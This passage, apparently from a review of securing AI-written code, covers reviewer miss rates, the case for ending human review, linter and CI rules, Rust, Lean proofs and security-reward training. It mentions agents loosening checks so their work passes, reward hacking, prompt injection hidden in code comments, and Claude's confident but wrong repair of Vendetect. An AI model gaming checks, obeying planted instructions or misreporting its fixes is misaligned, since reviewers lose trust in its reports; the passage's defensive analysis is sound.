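A discovery rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and a model flags 60 of those and 10% of the 900 sound ones. It raises 150 alarms, and 90 of them are false. Somebody has to read all 150, and people who keep finding nothing will start to skim. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a field study in which 17 professional developers found only 18% of an older AI-based detector's alerts useful. Current models are much better, but when most changes are sound, even a low rate of false alarms still produces a lot of them.

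It is harder to say whether models review their own code less strictly. Blain and Noiseux gave each of five models code it had written that contained proven flaws, and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 flaws. A model can therefore find flaws in its own code, but the researchers did not have other models review the same code, so we don't know whether another model would have found more. In the reruns by Deng and colleagues described earlier, telling an agent to review its own changes hardly reduced the flaws. The results may differ because Blain and Noiseux asked specifically about the security of short programs, which told the models what to look for.

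*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern about related models, which may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Its data could not test this because the pull requests did not record which model did each task. Until someone tests it, using a different company's model as the reviewer is a simple precaution.

A model's mistakes can also be persuasive. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a user who asked Claude for help when Vendetect, a tool for detecting plagiarised code, crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The reviewer, who had written the function months before, found the explanation plausible, and the crash no longer occurred after the change.

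After Claude's repair, Vendetect's output was wrong and its unit tests failed, so the reviewer went back to the original code to look for the real cause. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the Mac's file system treats as the same name. Vendetect had correctly reported the resulting error from Git, the program that stores the project's history. Claude's repair had suppressed that error by breaking a function that worked. The existing tests exposed this fault, which the reviewer could not have found by reading Claude's explanation.

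### The argument for ending human review

If people miss so much, perhaps they should stop. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. His argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through the team.
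2. Having people review all AI-written code gives false assurance and cannot keep up with the volume.
3. Human review now costs more than it is worth.

For the first premise, he cites agents' rapid progress in repairing real software and studies in which AI review comments were about as good as people's. The repairs only had to pass each project's tests, so they are weak evidence about defences that no test checks. Still, people without security instructions set a low standard, and the Airbnb results suggest that a model could meet it.

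The second premise has good support. Monperrus expects people to approve AI-written code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too long. In the 2022 experiment, people who received no security instructions found 3% and 21% of the planted flaws. But those who were asked to look for security problems found 46% and 61%. Monperrus therefore goes too far in calling the assurance from human review "illusory". The results favor giving reviewers a specific task over dismissing them.

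Monperrus reports that developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and that code authors often wait more than a day for comments. He gives no figure for the harm from flaws that a person would have caught and an agent would not. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", which is hard to reconcile with the identical scans described earlier that produced different findings.

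He addresses several objections himself. The first is that an agent may silently approve code it does not understand, so he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a merge and training them to admit uncertainty. The second is that models from the same family may write and overlook the same vulnerability, so he recommends reviewers that specialise in security. The third is that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. On accountability, he thinks that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, and he would keep a named person accountable where the law requires one.

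Monperrus would also keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture and changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given". The last exception is broad, because a missing defence usually reflects a requirement that nobody gave the agent, such as which files LocalAI's users may read. On security, then, he and his critics disagree more about how a team would recognise such changes than about whether people should review them.

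He suggests calling in a person when an agent reports uncertainty or when a change crosses a fixed risk threshold. Reports of uncertainty are a poor way to catch missing defences. The agents that exposed syft's password, for example, had no uncertainty to report. A threshold based on what the change touches does not depend on the agent noticing a problem.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

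How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose that a team merges N changes, of which a fraction p are vulnerable. A person misses a fraction m1 of the vulnerable ones and a model misses a fraction m2. If their misses are independent, the expected number that both miss is:

missed = N × p × m1 × m2

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and the person misses 50% of those and the model misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 vulnerable changes.

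Now suppose that spotting the flaw in 30 of the 100 vulnerable changes takes knowledge that neither reviewer has. Of the other 70, the person misses 20 and the model misses 10, so their overall miss rates are still 50% and 40%. Both miss those 30 and, if their other misses are independent, about three more (70 × 20/70 × 10/70), which makes 33. At worst, the person catches nothing that the model misses, and 40 get through.

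| How the misses overlap | Missed in 1,000 changes | Missed in 3,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 60 |
| Neither recognises 30% of the flaws | 33 | 99 |
| The person misses everything the model misses | 40 | 120 |

The formula for the general case replaces m2 with the model's miss rate on the flaws that the person missed. Measuring the two reviewers separately cannot give that rate.

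Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 35% of reviewers missed an SQL injection and 79% missed an unchecked number, an average of 57%. If a team met both flaws equally often, raising that average to the fifth power would predict a 6% chance that five reviewers all miss a flaw. But the five would almost never all miss the injection, and they would all miss the number about 30% of the time, so the actual chance would be about 15%. Models' failures also overlap when they write code. All six models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark failed on the same 252 of 450 tasks. If they had failed independently at the same rates, all six would have failed on only about 107.

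The Airbnb test comes close to measuring the number used in the general formula. All its vulnerabilities had got past the company's existing process, and the best model missed only 43% of those in pull requests, so the model's blind spots were far from identical to those of the process. The true overlap may be larger, because the test could not include vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

The table assumes that both reviewers are as careful with 3,000 changes as with 1,000. A model might be, but a person will not. Here are three things the person could do, with the misses independent and the other numbers as before:

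| What the person does with 3,000 changes | Vulnerable changes missed |
|---|---|
| Reads them all in a hurry and misses 90% of the flaws | 108 |
| Reads 1,000 at random with the usual care | 100 |
| Reads the riskiest 1,000, which contain 80% of the flaws, with the usual care | 72 |

These numbers are also only illustrative, but their order shows that requiring a person to approve every change can work less well than letting them skip two thirds of the changes. The gain depends on how well the team can identify the risky third.

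### Which changes need a person

Scanners and a reviewing model can look at every change, as long as someone checks their alarms. A person should read any change that alters what an outsider can do or weakens a check. Whether a change needs a human reader should depend on the files and operations it involves, not on how risky the author or agent thinks it is.

| The change | What the person should decide |
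|---|---|
| Suppresses a warning, skips a test or edits the build | Is the stated reason true, and when does the exception end? |
| Accepts a new kind of input | What must the program refuse? |
| Contacts a new destination | Which addresses may it reach? |
| Shows or exports data | Who may see each field? |
| Changes a login or a permission | Who may do this, and to whose data? |
| Does none of these | Nothing, unless the change is in a random sample |

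The random sample tests the sorting. If a person reads 50 of the supposedly harmless changes each month and keeps finding vulnerabilities, the rule for choosing changes is wrong.

The questions in the table are about policy because a person can know things about policy that are in neither the code nor the model. A model can draft the list of inputs, propose attacks and write the negative tests, but somebody has to tell it that the company promised its customers never to share their addresses with suppliers.

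Practitioners seem to want something similar. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 people, respondents said that before approving an AI-written change they cared more about independent reasoning than about tests or explanations. They also valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the code. These answers are self-reported, and the experiments suggest that many people do less than they say.

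For the archive service, a request to "please review this pull request" would probably produce comments on the code's structure. A better request would be:

> Customers can make this service fetch any web address, and it runs inside our network. Which addresses may it contact, and what stops it from contacting the others?

The human reviewer should write down their own answer before reading the model's report. Otherwise, a confident report that the address check is sufficient may persuade them, as Claude's explanation nearly persuaded Vendetect's author.

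## Making insecure code fail the build

If programmers and agents both stop working when nothing fails, review begins only after they have stopped. A team can also make insecure code fail the build, so that the author has to deal with it before review. Build rules give the weakest guarantee because they catch only particular ways of writing a fault. Libraries and languages give stronger guarantees, and proofs give the strongest because they cover every input. Training changes what a model tends to write, but the build still accepts the same code.

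### Rules for the three faults in the archive service

The linter is the cheapest place to start. With this configuration, Ruff rejects all three faults in the original archive service:

```toml
[lint]
extend-select = ["S501", "S202", "TID251"]

[lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"requests".msg = "Use downloads.fetch_public instead"

[lint.per-file-ignores]
"app/downloads.py" = ["TID251"]
"tests/**" = ["TID251"]
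```

`S501` rejects `verify=False`, and `S202` rejects a call to `extractall` without a safe filter. Linters can't check whether an address that a customer enters at run time is internal, so the third rule bans `requests` in all but one file. All downloads then have to go through `fetch_public`, a human-reviewed function in that file that refuses internal addresses and redirects.

An author can get past each rule without meaning to:

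| Fault | Rule | Code that the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate validation switched off | `S501` | `options = {"verify": False}`, then `requests.get(url, **options)` |
| Archive entries that leave their folder | `S202` | A loop that calls `archive.extract` on one entry at a time |
| Downloads from internal addresses | `TID251` | Another download library, or the command `curl` |

The negative tests described earlier catch all of these, however the code is written, because they attack the running program. The linter is still useful because it takes a second to run and points to the line at fault.

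Neither the rules nor the tests help much if the author can edit them. The build server can prevent this with three commands:

```sh
git restore --source=origin/main --staged --worktree ci tests/security
ruff check --config ci/ruff.toml --ignore-noqa .
pytest -c ci/pytest.ini --confcutdir=tests/security tests/security
```

The first command restores the team's version of the rules and security tests, undoing any edits the change made to them. The second makes Ruff ignore `# noqa` comments, so an exception has to go into `ci/ruff.toml`, where someone other than the author must approve it. The third stops settings elsewhere in the project from altering how the security tests run. The server must take the commands from the main branch, or the author could edit those too.

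Requiring approval for exceptions delays the justified ones. Most of the suppressions that Joos and colleagues inspected were justified, so approvers will mostly be confirming good exceptions.

When a negative test hidden from the agent fails, the build should report only which of the seven questions the test belongs to. If the build prints the hostile address, the agent can pass the test by blocking only that address.

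Google tried build rules on a very large scale when it announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would reject apps with certain kinds of faulty certificate code. For *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020), Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues submitted 18 test apps containing such code, and the store accepted 16. It accepted an empty validation method even when they named it `TrustAllTrustManager`. One of the two blocked apps ignored certificate errors in web pages, but the store accepted the same code behind a debugging switch. The other contained a faulty library function that never ran. The researchers also scanned 15,000 published apps and found faulty certificate code in 5,511, though their tool could not show how much of it was in use.

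A team should therefore test its rules as it tests its code, by putting each fault back and confirming that the build fails.

### Libraries that make a security failure visible

A library can turn a silent security failure into a visible one. Gutmann recommends that security functions "fail obviously even if the user ignores return codes". In the product that sent its message key unencrypted, the RSA function had failed and left the key where the encrypted version should have been. Gutmann would have such a function fill its output with zeros first and write the real result last. The product would then have sent zeros, so the receiver could not have decrypted the message and the first ordinary test would have failed.

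He gives a real example of this kind of repair. Under heavy load, Microsoft's web server IIS sometimes sent users' data back to them unencrypted, because two parts of the program shared one area of memory. Microsoft gave each part its own area and cleared the one for encrypted data between uses, so the worst possible result was a message full of zeros.

Gutmann also tells library developers not to leave callers a problem that the developers could not solve themselves. OpenSSL's random number generator should have collected its own unpredictable input and let callers add more. Libraries should offer functions for whole tasks, such as "encrypt a file with a password", instead of ciphers and modes. The VPN vendor who left stray bytes unencrypted could not have made that mistake with such a function, but Gutmann notes that a programmer can still store the password in readable form.

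The same approach works for permissions. Here are two ways to declare a function that finds an invoice:

```python
def load_invoice(number: int) -> Invoice: ...
def load_invoice(number: int, viewer: Customer) -> Invoice: ...
```

If the function that fetches invoices doesn't require the viewer as an argument, a page that never checks who is asking will still work. If the function does require the viewer, and returns only the invoices that viewer may see, a page that leaves out the viewer fails the type checker and crashes when it runs. A programmer can still pass the wrong viewer, but can no longer cause the fault just by forgetting to pass one.

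### Certificate settings instead of certificate code

Fahl and colleagues wanted to take certificate code away from app programmers altogether. In their modified version of Android, the operating system validated every certificate, and an app could not replace that step. A programmer with a test server could switch validation off for one app on their own device without affecting customers' phones. Programmers could set up pinning with a few lines in the app's settings file.

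To find out whether this would break anything, the researchers searched their collection of 13,500 apps for custom validation code and found 3,464 pieces of it:

| What the custom code did | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted every certificate | 3,098 |
| Checked only the expiry date | 263 |
| Pinned a certificate | 47 |
| Added logging to the normal validation | 32 |
| Added a hostname check | 16 |
| Trusted fewer authorities | 8 |

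The code in the first two rows, 97% of the total, made the app less secure. The new system had a setting for everything the code in the other rows did. Most of the insecure apps did not need their custom code, since 97.1% of the servers that the vulnerable apps contacted had valid certificates. All 14 developers from the earlier interviews said the settings would meet their needs.

At about the same time, Tendulkar and Enck (2014) proposed similar settings in *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities*. They estimated that 57% of the 3,302 apps with their own SSL connections would benefit. But they thought it "overly limiting" to forbid custom code, because some apps would always have unusual needs.

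Android 7 introduced such settings in 2016 and left the old route open. For a programmer with a test server, the Android Developers Blog (2016) recommended an entry like this:

```xml
<debug-overrides>
  <trust-anchors>
    <certificates src="user" />
  </trust-anchors>
</debug-overrides>
```

The app then trusts certificates the programmer has installed, but only in debugging builds. Google Play does not accept debugging builds, so a programmer who forgets to remove the entry does no harm.

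This part of the change seems to have worked. Among 1.3 million free apps, Oltrogge and colleagues found 10,085 that used the debugging entry and only 41 that they could clearly identify as having a debugging tool's certificate in their live settings.

The settings were less effective when programmers wanted weaker security in the released app. About 7% of the apps had custom settings, and 89% of those were less secure than Android's defaults. Many re-enabled unencrypted connections, which Android 9 had turned off. At least 1,609 contained an example, pasted from an advertising library's documentation, that allowed unencrypted traffic to every site except the placeholder `example.com`.

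Custom code can also override the settings, and that code may come from another company's library rather than from the app's programmer. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) describes a widespread practice in which one piece of code replaces the default validation for all of an app's connections, sometimes with no validation at all.

Fahl's stricter design would have closed that route, with little apparent harm to the apps of 2013. Nobody has tried it on a live app store, so it is unclear what programmers would have done instead. The team also predicted that an operating system in charge of validation could improve it for many apps at once, and that prediction has held up better. mutkuensert (2026), in *Network security precautions in Android*, reports that Android 17 enforces *certificate transparency* by default. This system helps website owners discover certificates that an authority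 has wrongly issued in their name.

### Languages that reject a whole class of faults

A library protects only the programs that use it properly, whereas a language's rules apply to every line. This Rust code does not compile:

```rust
let mut themes = vec![String::from("dark")];
let first = &themes[0];
themes.clear();
println!("{first}");
```

The third line frees the text that `first` refers to, and the fourth tries to print it. An equivalent C program would usually compile and then read memory that might hold something else, such as another user's data. Rust cannot catch every memory fault at compile time. If a program uses an index beyond the end of a list, Rust normally stops it at run time, so the program crashes instead of leaking data.

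In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep of Google reports that as Android's developers wrote more of their new code in Rust, memory faults fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. The team had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

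The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had many more years to find faults in the older code, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. If the Rust code contained 20 such faults, its rate would be four per million lines, still 250 times lower than the older code's. Android's developers also spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

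The one fault was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, in code marked `unsafe`. This keyword lets a programmer do things that the compiler cannot verify, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks. The fault never reached a public release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with regions that programs cannot access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently overwriting data.

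An agent that cannot resolve a memory error might use `unsafe` to get around it, much as others use `any` in TypeScript. A team that does not need `unsafe` can put `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a Rust library, and the compiler will reject the keyword throughout that library, though not in its dependencies. The build should check that the line is still there.

A compiler that rules out memory faults will still accept a program that prints its signing password.

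### Proof, and the code around it

A programmer can cover properties like that one by proving them in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The programmer states as a *theorem* that a program has some property for every possible input. The compiler accepts the theorem only if each step of its proof is valid, so code that compiles is correct with respect to the stated property.

The statement itself can be too weak:

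```lean
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem is that the result is always in order, and Lean accepts the proof. But the function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which is in order because it contains nothing. A proper specification would also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, a theorem that the archive service never writes outside its folder would be true of a service that writes nothing. It also would not show that internal addresses are protected.

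A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the program. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) examines how much can go wrong with those assumptions in Axon, a compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean under Rinard's supervision. Axon's basic translation steps have proofs that the output behaves like the original program. Its optimisations, which make programs faster, have no such proof. Instead, each produces a certificate explaining why its result is equivalent, and a proved checker discards the result if the explanation fails.

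Three parts had no proof: the parser that reads a program's text, the printers that write text out, and the model of the processor. The model describes what each machine instruction does, and the proofs assume it is right.

Rinard tested these parts with random programs. He ran 8,200 short sequences of instructions through the model and on a real processor, and 82% exposed a defect. In one, the model compared fractional numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reversed the order of negative ones. The proofs were valid, but for a machine on which −2 is greater than −1. He also had Axon print 13.77 million random programs and read them back. Every one failed on its first line, because the printer declared each variable separately and the parser expected a single declaration.

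Random instructions include combinations that the compiler may seldom produce, so these rates do not mean that 82% of programs compiled with Axon would misbehave. Axon had worked on the small set of benchmarks that guided its development. But the defects were easy to find, which suggests that nobody had tested these parts much.

The proved checker performed well. In one case, an optimisation was wrong because it let a value the program would never use overwrite one it still needed. The checker rejected the optimisation, so the compiled program was slower but correct.

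Agents then repaired all the defects and the cases where the checker had rejected an optimisation. Afterwards, 4,600 new instruction sequences and 18 million new printed programs produced no failures. Rinard looked for signs that the agent had written code to suit its tests and found none. If it had, a handful of repairs would probably not have been enough to fix programs it had never seen.

Eight of the 14 repairs for rejected optimisations changed the checker, usually so that it accepted more. In an ordinary project, it would be a bad sign if an agent loosened a check until its own work passed. Here, each change needed a new proof that the checker still accepted only correct results. A team that uses proofs this way can let an agent edit the checks, as long as the agent cannot change the theorem or its assumptions.

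Lean programmers can silence a check with the word `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and causes only a warning. The build should treat `sorry` as an error and run `#print axioms` on the main theorems to list every assumption they depend on.

### Training on security rewards

Developers can also use security checks while training a model, giving the full reward only to code that passes both the ordinary tests and a security check. The choice of check matters even more here, because training reinforces whatever passes.

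The simplest choice is a static analyser. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) defined the reward for a program as

R = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

where the security score drops if the analyser Bandit reports a problem. In the pilot, Bandit found nothing in any program, so every program got the full 0.4. A constant like that cannot teach a model anything, because it does not favour one attempt over another.

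In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect whether code contained a given type of weakness. Code that it classified as secure earned two points. Code less than half as long as the original answer lost two points, because an empty program would always count as secure. After training, the code-writing models scored about 10% higher on a combined measure of security and function, while earlier methods had lowered that score by 14% to 54%.

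On four collections of test code, the judge caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. A model trained this way can therefore earn the full reward for code with a flaw that the judge tends to miss.

A successful attack is better evidence that code is insecure than a judge's opinion. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the model being trained loses the security reward for a program only if an attack on that program visibly works. The researchers measure the result on 164 separate tasks, with tests that play no part in the reward. They save computing time by having another model write the attacks once, after it reads the untrained model's code. The attacks may therefore not suit the mistakes the trained model makes later.

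*AuraForge* produces attacks like these in bulk from repairs to real software. Its 679 training tasks cover 177 types of weakness, and training on them improved both function and security. It has not yet used the attacks as rewards.

*SecureVibe* (2026) reports that security training carried over to SusVibes and another benchmark that the model had not trained on, and also improved its general coding. On SusVibes, the model had a smaller gap between its functional and secure rates than GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model. That comparison can mislead, because completing fewer tasks limits how large the gap can be. For example, a model with a functional rate of 90% and a secure rate of 25% would have a gap of 65 points, while one with rates of 50% and 14% would have a gap of 36, even though about 72% of the working code is vulnerable in both cases.

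None of this training guarantees anything about a particular program, so the build needs the same checks whichever model wrote the code.

### When a check becomes the next thing to satisfy

The main objection to failing the build is that whoever writes the code will treat a security check like any other error and find the easiest way to make it go away. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, says that training can reward "any artifact that avoids a checker". People also evade checks. Android's programming tools warn anyone who pins a certificate without adding a backup, which the app would need if the first one had to be replaced. Oltrogge and colleagues found backups that began with `AAAAAA`, and others that were copies of the first pin with one character changed. These removed the warning but left the app without a usable backup.

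How far the objection holds depends on what the check examines:

| What the check examines | Easiest way to pass without the protection | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Something that usually accompanies the protection, such as a second pin or a seed | Supply a dummy | Yes |
| Known attacks | Block only those attacks | Partly, and less so if some are hidden |
| Every use of memory in safe Rust | Write `unsafe` | Not within the safe code |
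| A proved property | Weaken the theorem or add an assumption | Not while both are protected |

A check that authors can evade may still be useful if the evasion is easier to see than the original fault. For example, an `unsafe` block is easier to find than a hidden memory fault because a reviewer can search for the word. OpenSSL's test for a seed worked less well because authors could pass it with a constant string, which looked like proper seeding. Before adding a check, a team can ask what the laziest way to pass it would look like and whether a reviewer would notice.

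The objection does not apply to a rule that the author's code cannot affect. If the company's network blocks the archive service from connecting to any internal machine, the service cannot reach one, however an agent rewrites the address check. But somebody first has to decide which machines the service may contact, and the build can pass even if nobody has.
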